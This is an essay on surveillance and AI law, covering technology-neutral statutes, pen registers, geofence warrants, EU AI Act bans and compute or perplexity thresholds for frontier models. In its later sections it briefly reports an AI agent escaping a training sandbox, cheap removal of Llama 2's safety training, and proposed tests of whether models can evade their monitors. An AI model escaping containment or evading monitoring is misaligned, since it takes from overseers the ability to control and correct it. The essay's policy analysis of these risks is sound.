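According to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), the law's drafters intended it to accommodate changes in technology. But they wrote categories that sounded general and were based in good part on the technology of the time, as European officials did when they defined a communications service as one that conveys signals.

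Judges made the most important repair. The Fourth Amendment to the American constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and a search for evidence of crime normally requires a warrant. In 2010 a federal appeals court considered the case of Steven Warshak, a seller of herbal supplements, whose provider had given investigators about 27,000 of his emails without one. The court compared email to letters and telephone calls and held that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed this. (Warshak still lost on the point, because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith.)

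The ruling was binding in only four states, but large providers began to demand warrants everywhere. In 2013 the Justice Department told Congress that the 180-day line no longer had a principled basis, and in 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to remove it. The Senate never voted on the bill, and the line is still in the statute. In March 2026, *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory Coherence* (Cooper, 2026) still called for technology-neutral rules and proposed four targeted repairs.

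### Ohm's case for laws that expire

Paul Ohm, a law professor who had worked on computer crime at the Justice Department, disagreed with that remedy in *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010). His objection was about who makes the decision when a new tool arrives.

Suppose legislators let the police use a certain device with few restrictions. They know roughly what it collects, how many people it affects and how much work it takes to use, and they choose the safeguards accordingly. If the statute names the device, their approval covers only what they considered, but if it describes a function, the approval extends to every later tool that performs that function, however much more the tool collects. No legislator has to vote for the extension, and few may know about it. The police choose the tool, government lawyers decide that the old words cover it, and a judge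 may approve the application in secret without hearing from the person under surveillance.

A surveillance power tied to a named technology shrinks as people stop using that technology. The police then have to go back to the legislature, explain what they want to do and accept a public argument over the terms. Obsolescence, the usual objection to naming a technology, therefore works like an expiry date. Ohm considers this repeated review worth having, even though legislators would have to act more often and investigators might go without a useful tool while they waited.

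The argument works only if the police may not use a tool until a law authorises it, which is not always true. In 1979, an English judge refused James Malone's request to declare telephone tapping unlawful, because no law prohibited it. The European Court of Human Rights reversed that presumption in 1984, in a case Malone brought against Britain. It held that Britain had violated his right to privacy because no adequate law governed either the tapping or giving police records of the numbers dialled from a telephone. Under that ruling, the police cannot use a power once it has lapsed, whereas under the English judge's approach they might be left with no rules to follow.

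### The pen register after 2001

A pen register is a device that records the numbers dialled from a telephone. Brookings' *Administration wiretap proposal hits the right issues but goes too far* explains that the clicks of a rotary telephone once moved an actual pen. In 1979 the US Supreme Court held that using a pen register was not a search, because callers voluntarily give the numbers to the telephone company. Congress responded in 1986 by requiring a court order, but the order is easy to get. A government lawyer only has to certify that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation, and the judge must then issue it.

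The 1986 definition of a pen register covered a device that identified numbers sent over "the telephone line to which such device is attached". In October 2001, less than seven weeks after the September 11 attacks, Congress replaced it in the USA PATRIOT Act with one that covers any device or process that captures "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" from any kind of electronic communication, as long as it does not capture the contents. The Brookings article, written while the proposal was before Congress, accepted that some new legislation was justified but recommended that anything passed in a hurry expire after two years. Congress set an expiry date for many of the Act's surveillance powers but did not set one for the new definition.

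Ohm's prediction came true in several ways. One involved the IMSI-catcher, a device that imitates a mobile-phone mast so that nearby phones connect to it and reveal their identity and location. Izant (2016) explains that in 1994 Congress barred investigators from obtaining a subscriber's location with a pen-register order alone, but did not say what they did need and did not foresee that agencies would soon collect the information themselves. By 2005 a Justice Department manual was discussing such collection under the term "signaling information" in the amended definition. Prosecutors also combined pen-register orders with orders under other parts of the 1986 Act to track phones without a warrant. Bankston, in *Only the DOJ Knows*, describes how prosecutors repeatedly applied in secret for surveillance that Congress had not intended, often leaving their arguments implicit. The Justice Department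 did not adopt a general policy of getting warrants for IMSI-catchers until 2015.

The widened definition also applied to intelligence work. From 2004 to 2011 a secret court allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of internet communications in bulk under pen-register powers. In 2022 Criminal Legal News reported that the Drug Enforcement Administration was using the same low standard to obtain records from messaging apps. Congress had not voted on any of these uses in advance.

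But the old definition also had a serious weakness. In 1995 a federal magistrate judge in California concluded that agents needed no order to use a device that picked up mobile phones' signals from the air, because the law covered only devices attached to a telephone line. Orin Kerr, another law professor who had worked on computer crime at the Justice Department, argued in 2003 that the PATRIOT Act's change had therefore protected privacy to some extent, by requiring at least a court order for internet surveillance that investigators might otherwise have carried out without one.

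Both of them have a point, because the pen-register law limits a power as well as granting it. Congress made the trigger neutral in 2001 but kept an obligation designed for telephone numbers. A list of calls reveals a fair amount about someone, but a phone's movements or the addressing information in a year of online messages reveal much more. The judge's role nevertheless remained a formality. A neutral trigger would have been less worrying if the obligation had become stricter as the tools collected more.

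An expiry date can produce the review that Ohm wants without relying on wording that becomes obsolete, provided legislators know what they are renewing. In 2013 a leak revealed that the NSA had been collecting nearly all domestic call records since 2006. Pell and Soghoian (2013) note in *A Lot More Than a Pen Register, and Less Than a Wiretap* that the programme relied on a classified interpretation of section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, which only some members of Congress had known about. Section 215 covered "any tangible things", about as neutral as a grant of power can be, but it had an expiry date. Congress renewed it several times while the interpretation was secret, then ended the bulk programme when the next deadline arrived in 2015, after the leak.

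### The same quarrel in copyright

The power that copyright law gives private owners can also grow without a vote. *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2016) challenges the American Copyright Act of 1976, which treats old and new technologies alike so that Congress need not keep revising it. Reading a book on a screen, unlike reading it in print, involves copying, because the device copies the text into its memory. A neutral right to control copying can therefore cover activities that owners never used to control.

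Greenberg would replace the neutral text with a list of technologies in which owners have a right to exploit their work. An agency would decide whether a new technology was similar enough to one on the list, and in most cases the owner would receive a fee but could not stop the use. In *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, Linford accepts much of Greenberg's criticism but doubts the proposed solution. Some of the errors that Greenberg blames on neutrality came from judges who departed from it, and officials would find it just as hard as judges do to decide whether a new technology resembles an old one.

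Craig (2016), in *Technological Neutrality*, keeps the term "neutrality" but redefines it. Her examples come from Canadian copyright law. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Canada held that the digital copies a broadcaster makes while preparing a programme are reproductions like any others, even though the older analogue process had involved different copying. Craig calls this approach "technology blindness". She argues that real neutrality would preserve the law's balance between owners and users, which would sometimes require judges to change owners' rights. She calls this "equilibrium adjustment", a term from Kerr's work on the police.

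### Kerr's defence of neutral doctrine

Kerr's defence of neutrality starts with the third-party doctrine, the rule that people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a company such as a bank. Before telephones, two people planning a robbery had to go out to meet, where a police officer could see them. Now they can plan it from home by telephone. If the Constitution also protected the telephone company's records, Kerr argues, technology would let criminals hide what the police could once observe. On this view, the doctrine is neutral because it leaves the police about as well informed as they were before.

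A critic at the Cato Institute answered that houses hide crime too, and that society accepts this because the privacy of honest people indoors is worth more. The critic also questioned why the buildings of the late 1700s should set the limits of people's rights. The blog Unenumerated (2005) pointed out that what counts as preserving a balance depends on the starting date. Governments tend to choose a time when surveillance was unusually easy, such as the era of central telephone exchanges and copper wires.

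Kerr's broader theory, which he set out in 2011 and developed in a 2025 book, applies in both directions. If a new technology greatly expands the government's power, judges should tighten the rules to restore the old limits, and if it greatly reduces that power, they may loosen them. This partly answers Ohm, because constitutional limits could tighten as the tools become more powerful, so a neutral grant would do less harm. But this adjustment works only if judges notice the change, agree that it matters and act in time.

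### Heat, phone masts and Google's location records

*Kyllo* (2001) is the easiest case for the theory. A federal agent used a thermal imager on a house in Oregon and found unusually warm areas, which suggested lamps for growing marijuana. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, although nobody had entered the house. It wanted to preserve the degree of privacy that people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. But it limited the rule to technology "not in general public use", and a thermal camera that attaches to a phone now costs a few hundred dollars. The rule may therefore protect less as the equipment gets cheaper, even if no court changes it.

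*Carpenter* (2018) concerned records of the cell towers to which a robbery suspect's phone had connected. Investigators had obtained the records with an order under the 1986 Act, which required less than probable cause. Police have always been free to follow people in public, but doing so for long was usually too expensive. The Court held that collecting seven days of these records was a search, and it refused to apply the third-party doctrine because a person can hardly live without a phone. The ruling thus replaced another of the Act's standards with a warrant requirement.

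*Carpenter* looks like a textbook adjustment, yet Kerr thinks it was wrong because the location data were not precise enough to justify one. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of his book, makes the obvious objection that a judge can apply the old rule by analogy or replace it in the name of balance, and the theory fits either result.

The location records in the Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) were much more precise than those in Timothy Carpenter's case. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, police with no suspect obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search its location records for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then gave the police two hours of movements for nine of them, and then named three, including Okello Chatrie. Its records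 placed a phone within about 20 metres, typically 720 times a day, whereas mast records had placed Carpenter's phone in an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles, about 101 times a day.

The government argued that two hours was too short to count as a search, and Justice Gorsuch asked why it should count when an officer could have followed Chatrie for that long. Justice Kagan answered in the majority opinion that an officer has to decide in advance whom to follow. With Google's database, the police can choose any person or place afterwards and pick whichever two hours suit them, so the short window hardly limits them. The Court held, six to three, that obtaining the data was a search. Gorsuch agreed with the result, but because the records were Chatrie's property. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. The case concerned data that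 the police had demanded, not data that agencies buy.

Justice Alito objected in dissent that legislatures should take the lead on new technology and that the procedure was already obsolete. Google had moved the records onto users' devices in July 2025 and said it could no longer answer such warrants. The Court's delay is a serious problem for Kerr's theory. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, but the Court did not rule until six years later.

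But the obsolescence matters less because the ruling is broad. It covers historical cell-phone location information generally, so it should still apply when another company collects the same information by another method. *Modern Safeguards for Modern Surveillance*, by Hosein and Palow, describes how Congress and the courts used to make up for each other's failures. For example, Congress restricted wiretapping in 1934 after the Supreme Court had declined to, and regulated pen registers after the 1979 ruling. Writing in 2013, Hosein and Palow found that legislatures had largely lost interest in adding safeguards. Congress's failure to fix the 180-day line suggests that waiting for it to act would have left phone users with very little protection.

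### Different rules for granting and limiting power

Koops (2006) argues in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* that a law should avoid naming technologies as far as it can while still giving people enough legal certainty. How far it can go depends on the rule's aim, how fast the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room judges have to interpret the text. General wording is better suited to a fast-changing technology, and specific wording to cases where people urgently need certainty. Utah's signature law was attractive because it offered that certainty. Legislators can also combine the two by putting broad principles in a statute and details in lower-level rules that officials review periodically.

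In surveillance law, the choice between specific and neutral wording should depend mainly on whether the rule grants power or limits it. A power granted for a named technology usefully ends when that technology does, but a limit written the same way ends too, and people lose its protection. The Dutch constitution protected letters, telephone calls and telegrams by name, which left the status of email in doubt until a 2022 amendment extended the protection to telecommunications in general. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) accordingly uses technology-neutral guidelines in its model policy for geofence warrants, which would let police use these warrants only for the most serious crimes and only after meeting strict exhaustion requirements.

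The two kinds of mistake also differ in how likely they are to be corrected. An agency that loses a useful power knows at once and has lawyers to ask for it back, but the people whose messages it reads may never find out. The 1986 Act is an example of both. Congress widened its pen-register provision within weeks when investigators wanted more room, but has left its outdated email protection in place for forty years. The emergency of 2001 explains some of the speed of the first change, but hardly explains why the email protection has stayed the same for so long.

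Many laws grant and limit power at once, so drafters have to separate the two parts. The city council could prohibit every department from identifying people on video by any method, and list exceptions that lapse after three years, such as face recognition in searches for missing children. The ban would cover a new tool as soon as the police bought it, and they would have to ask publicly for permission to use it. This process would sometimes delay their use of a helpful tool by months. A council friendly to the police might also renew every exception without looking closely, much as Congress kept renewing section 215.

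## The case for restricting techniques and capabilities

The city council's ban would stop its own police from using software to identify people on video, but anyone could still build and sell that software. Supporters of stricter rules think that some AI systems need to be restricted before anyone uses them. They would prohibit certain techniques, or stop developers from building systems above a certain level of ability.

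### Why act before anyone uses a system

Some harms cannot be undone. If a company misuses personal data, a court can order it to delete the data and pay damages. But if someone uses an AI system to help design a virus and starts a pandemic, a court cannot bring back the dead, and no defendant could pay for the damage. Rules on use work mainly by threatening a penalty afterwards, which does little good if the culprit is unknown, dead or indifferent to punishment.

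Users are also hard to police once they have their own copy of a model. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. Safety training offers little protection after that. Later that year Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed it from the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for less than $200. This argument is weaker for models that stay on a company's servers, because the company can monitor requests and close accounts, though it loses that control if someone steals the weights.

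Other dangers may arise before a model has any users. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A purpose rule would hardly have applied, since training a model is a lawful purpose and no customer was involved. The same problem arises when a company uses a new model to help build the next one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, argues that developers must avoid such recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

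Finally, large training runs are easier to find than misuse. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that such runs need huge quantities of scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track. Researchers also found "scaling laws", which roughly predict a model's abilities from the resources used to train it. A government could therefore watch a few companies and know roughly what their models would be able to do, whereas a rule on use might require it to watch millions of people.

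These arguments support strict rules for a fairly narrow class of systems. They give little reason to apply such rules to software that sorts job applications, for example. That software can do serious harm, but an employer can usually discover and correct its mistakes.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU AI Act are the best-known bans in AI law. The first eight took effect in February 2025, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most of the prohibitions ban a technique only when it is combined with a particular purpose, setting or effect.

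| What Article 5 prohibits | Technique or data | Purpose, setting or effect |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Distorts behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Any AI system | Takes advantage of age, disability or poverty, with the same kind of effect |
| Social scoring | Scores based on behaviour or personality over time | Leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
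| Predicting crime by individuals | Profiling or personality traits alone | Assesses the risk that someone will commit an offence |
| Scraping faces | Untargeted collection from the internet or CCTV | Builds or expands a face-recognition database |
| Reading emotions | Biometric data, such as faces and voices | At work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Sorting people by biometrics | Biometric data | Deduces race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation |
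| Live identification at a distance | Real-time biometric identification | Law enforcement in public places, with exceptions |

The ban on scraping faces comes closest to regulating technique alone. A company that indiscriminately collects pictures to build a database of faces breaks the ban even if it only wants to find missing children. The ban on social scoring is nearly the opposite, because it depends mostly on how an organisation treats people and hardly at all on how it calculates the score.

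Joining the two elements spares many harmless uses. A lorry company may use a camera that detects when a driver is falling asleep, because the emotion ban does not cover tiredness and in any case has an exception for safety. But joining them also leaves gaps. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, so an employer may still run software that looks for anger in the wording of employees' messages. Employees might reasonably find this just as intrusive.

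The rule on live identification has the most exceptions. Police may use it to look for victims of abduction or trafficking and for missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Their country must first have passed a law allowing it, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each use. Searching recorded footage is not banned, although other rules apply, and the whole Act exempts systems used only for national security. Legislators made the rule so strict because live identification can make people feel constantly watched and discourage them from protesting. A remedy years later can't undo a missed protest. That reasoning applies nearly as well to footage that police search the following morning, so the line between live and recorded video looks more like a political compromise than a difference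 in harm.

The original list did not cover tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. In early January 2026, X users were getting Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women in photographs, and some of the images showed children. The amendments that the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 added a ban covering sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. Companies have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

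The new ban applies to systems made for producing such material, to people who use a system to produce it, and to companies that sell a system without reasonable safeguards against producing it. This last part is close to a capability rule. A rule about the maker's purposes would not cover a general image generator, because its maker has no improper purpose. But the generator can undress people in photographs unless the company prevents it, and a victim can do little once the pictures have spread. A company may still sell a general image generator if it takes reasonable precautions, so the public loses much less than it would under a ban on image generators.

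### Counting the arithmetic in a training run

Article 5 lists particular practices, but a general-purpose model can do far more than any list could name, so legislators also use training compute as a proxy for danger. For language models, a standard approximation is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. To predict one token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter. That makes six.

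Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was about this size. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took only about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

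Inspectors could check the figure against the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common chip in 2024, can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and in practice might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 16,000 of them would need about 65 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost roughly $50 million. Training on this scale would have to be deliberate, and the chips, electricity bill and rental contract would all be evidence of it.

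The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has "high-impact capabilities" and gives its developer extra duties concerning systemic risk. The developer may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model trained with less compute if it considers the model just as capable. American measures have mostly used a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above that figure, or above 10<sup>23</sup> if they trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, which became law later that year, and New York's RAISE Act also use 10<sup>26</sup>. The 400-billion-parameter model is well above the European threshold but used only about a third of the compute needed to reach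 the American one.

These laws use compute to decide who must assess risks, publish information or report incidents, and none of them prohibits training a large model. A ban could use the same compute threshold, but errors would then be more serious. A company whose harmless model exceeded the threshold would lose the model instead of just having to do some paperwork, as it does now.

New figures from Anthropic suggest that dangerous training runs may become harder to spot. On 4 December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and said that Anthropic had recommended a threshold of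 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers since June. He expected this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). A commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" does not rule out that the largest Claude models used more. Even so, a regulator that lowers its threshold to keep up has to monitor more training runs, each of which is easier to hide.

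### A prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement that addressed capability directly rather than through compute, which is only a proxy for it. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

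The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who also signed, described the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. He said it was not a ban in the usual sense.

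A statute would need more detail than the statement gives. An inspector cannot tell whether an unfinished model will outperform all humans, and by the time it does, the developer has already broken the law and perhaps created the danger. The statement also does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus. Supporters can fairly reply that the statement was meant to set a goal, and that legislators can work out the tests later, as they do for drugs and aircraft. But a ban on superintelligence would then, in practice, be a ban on exceeding some measurable proxy for it.

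A year later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They call it imperative to continue building smarter AI, but also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

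Their reason is that even if developers align a system perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). If they are right, no rule on purposes could be enough, because the danger would remain even if everyone's purposes were good.

The 2025 statement would bar everyone from building superintelligence while the science is unsettled, whereas OpenAI's plan would let developers keep approaching it and passing it, one threshold at a time. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that shares the title of OpenAI's post, dismissed the plan as a fancy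 way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh on the idea, but it is a reasonable description of the plan's first version.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman did suggest a unit of measurement. A week earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had argued for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers calculate it on text that the model did not see in training. For each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and the developer records the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of *n* tokens,

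log-perplexity = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>n</sub>) / *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose the text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplied together they make 1/64. The log-perplexity is ln 64 / 3, or about 1.39, and the perplexity is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, with a log-perplexity of zero, so lower is better.

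Log-perplexity is the "loss" that developers try to reduce in pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values that OpenAI released. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37% to 47%. This gain of ten percentage points reflects a large difference in ability because the remaining mistakes are the difficult ones.

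Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68, though he did not know what they would be. He also expected models to become harder to audit. He therefore proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would commit not to cross until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example of such a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

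The proposal had some urgency because pretraining loss appeared to be falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation organisation METR, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year. At the new rate, a drop from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months instead of nearly three years. The estimate depends on few models and on text from OpenAI's own code. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) notes that some of the apparent change might come from how the company measured it, though its author doubts this.

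Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a trigger for a capability rule. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the model's perplexity does not change. Developers can also forecast perplexity before a large run and measure it during the run, so they could stop before crossing a limit.

Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026) observed in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose a model gives the word "turnstile" a probability of 1/4. If the word is one token, the perplexity is 4. If it is two tokens, "turn" and "stile", each with a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, although the model has predicted the word no better. OpenAI employees replied that it would not be hard to adjust for this,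 and measuring perplexity per character instead of per token would remove most of the problem. The companies would also have to agree on a test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

### Anthropic's figures and objections

On 4 December Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published the loss curve of Anthropic's models in return, and argued that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit. The main problem is that loss measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as coding and can make it far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

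OpenAI's older models are an example of this. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports these figures from Kaplan's post. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
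| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a very low loss is almost certainly capable, but one with a higher loss may be capable too. A loss limit would therefore err mainly by missing capable models.

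Kaplan also thinks that a limit would be easy to evade. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains that a developer could change its training methods so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as useful. Davidmanheim had argued that pretraining perplexity is harder to manipulate than most measures, but conceded that it would be easy to spoil a model's score on a particular text deliberately. Most AI tests have to guard against developers who inflate their scores, but a limit would give developers a reason to lower them, which is much easier.

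The third objection is that a rule against improving pretraining could increase the danger it was meant to reduce. Companies would have reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks in which models earn rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also writes that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, so that progress would jump once the limit was lifted, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

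Kaplan's evidence is persuasive about loss alone, but Pachocki proposed using perplexity with other measurements. The comparisons also come mainly from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved and reinforcement learning accounted for most of the progress. Loss has fallen quickly since then, so it may follow capability more closely for the newest models. Relying on that would still be rash, because a company could go back to making most of its progress through reinforcement learning as soon as a limit gave it a reason to.

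Kaplan would keep sharing loss figures and add three measures: a general capability score after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the company and check the results, including those for models the public cannot use. The evasion tests seem the most valuable because they test for a danger directly instead of inferring it from general ability. But a score for a finished model cannot prevent an accident during training. Loss is available earlier, though it is a weaker indicator of danger, so there is a good case for using it to decide when to bring in the auditors and basing any prohibition on what they find.

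Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it internally for AI research. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement among the principles Amodei wants in legislation. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also preferred limits on compute or delays before using new models, and argued that any plan must slow down research as well as individual training runs. A company that trains no large models for a year but keeps improving its methods may then be able to build something much more dangerous.

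### What bans would cost

One objection to all these restrictions is that they would also prevent a great deal of good. OpenAI credits AI with speeding up scientific discovery, helping to find treatments for diseases and strengthening defences against cyberattacks. Judging by OpenAI's own figures, if developers had agreed in 2025 to stop at a log-perplexity of 0.80, they would have postponed the mathematical breakthroughs that began at about 0.76.

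People who want to prohibit superintelligence reply that most of the benefits don't require it. The 2025 statement acknowledged that AI tools might bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and objected to superintelligence. This reply is convincing for specialised systems such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins and can do nothing else. It is less convincing for mathematics, where the recent breakthroughs came from general models that can also write software and give advice on biology, so a limit strict enough to address the danger might well stop some of the useful work too.

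Supporters of a ban also argue that it would only delay the benefits of superintelligence, whereas a catastrophe would destroy them for good. The strength of this argument depends on how many lives superintelligence would save and how much the delay would reduce the risk. If superintelligence would save 5 million lives a year, a ten-year delay would mean 50 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, so a delay that achieved this would be worth it. But if superintelligence could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the same delay would mean 600 million more deaths and would have to reduce the risk by at least 7.5 percentage points to be worth it.

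Counting future generations greatly changes the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, if all the people who might ever live count equally, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now would accept only a much shorter delay. In either case, the delay would have to reduce the risk, which depends on whether researchers use the time to make AI safer and whether other developers stop too. OpenAI says that its pause in September hurt its competitive position, and it wants shared limits so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

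Holders of this view add that a mistaken ban is easier to correct than a mistaken release, because legislators can repeal a law but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Although this is true in principle, a ban can in practice outlast the reasons for it, partly because the patients whom an unbuilt system would have cured don't know who they are and cannot lobby for repeal. The conditions for lifting a ban therefore need as much care as the ban itself. Pachocki's concrete milestone in monitoring is a better condition than the 2025 statement's broad scientific consensus, because a few determined sceptics could withhold consensus indefinitely.

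## The case for regulating purposes and uses

A limit on what a model can do applies to everyone who uses it, including people who would never do harm with it. Supporters of purpose rules would rather target harmful uses. A model that writes a landlord's letter asking for a deposit can write the same letter for a swindler who owns no flats. The letters may be identical, but only the swindler's is a crime, because of facts about the sender that are not in the model.

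Fraud, discrimination, blackmail and negligence were against the law long before AI, so prosecutors and victims often need no new statute. A law against defrauding tenants also has no definition of AI that could go out of date. California's legislators had to revise the definition in SB 1047 before the bill reached the governor.

### Investors, researchers and civil-rights groups

These arguments appeal to people with different goals. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture-capital firm, wants fewer burdens on the startups it invests in. Perault (2025) sets out the firm's position in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. He argues that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer but does not dictate how factories make hammers. Legislators likewise left the internet's basic protocols alone and held people liable for what they did with them. Perault adds that rules on building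 models would favour large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance. He wants governments to enforce existing laws better, for example by training prosecutors to build cases that involve AI.

The hammer is a convenient example, because governments do regulate how companies make cars, medicines and aircraft, where one faulty design can injure thousands of people. The firm has since accepted some rules on models. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still begins with punishing harmful uses, but it also proposes a national transparency standard for more powerful models, with light disclosures such as who built the model and what its licence allows. It suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological attacks or evading human control.

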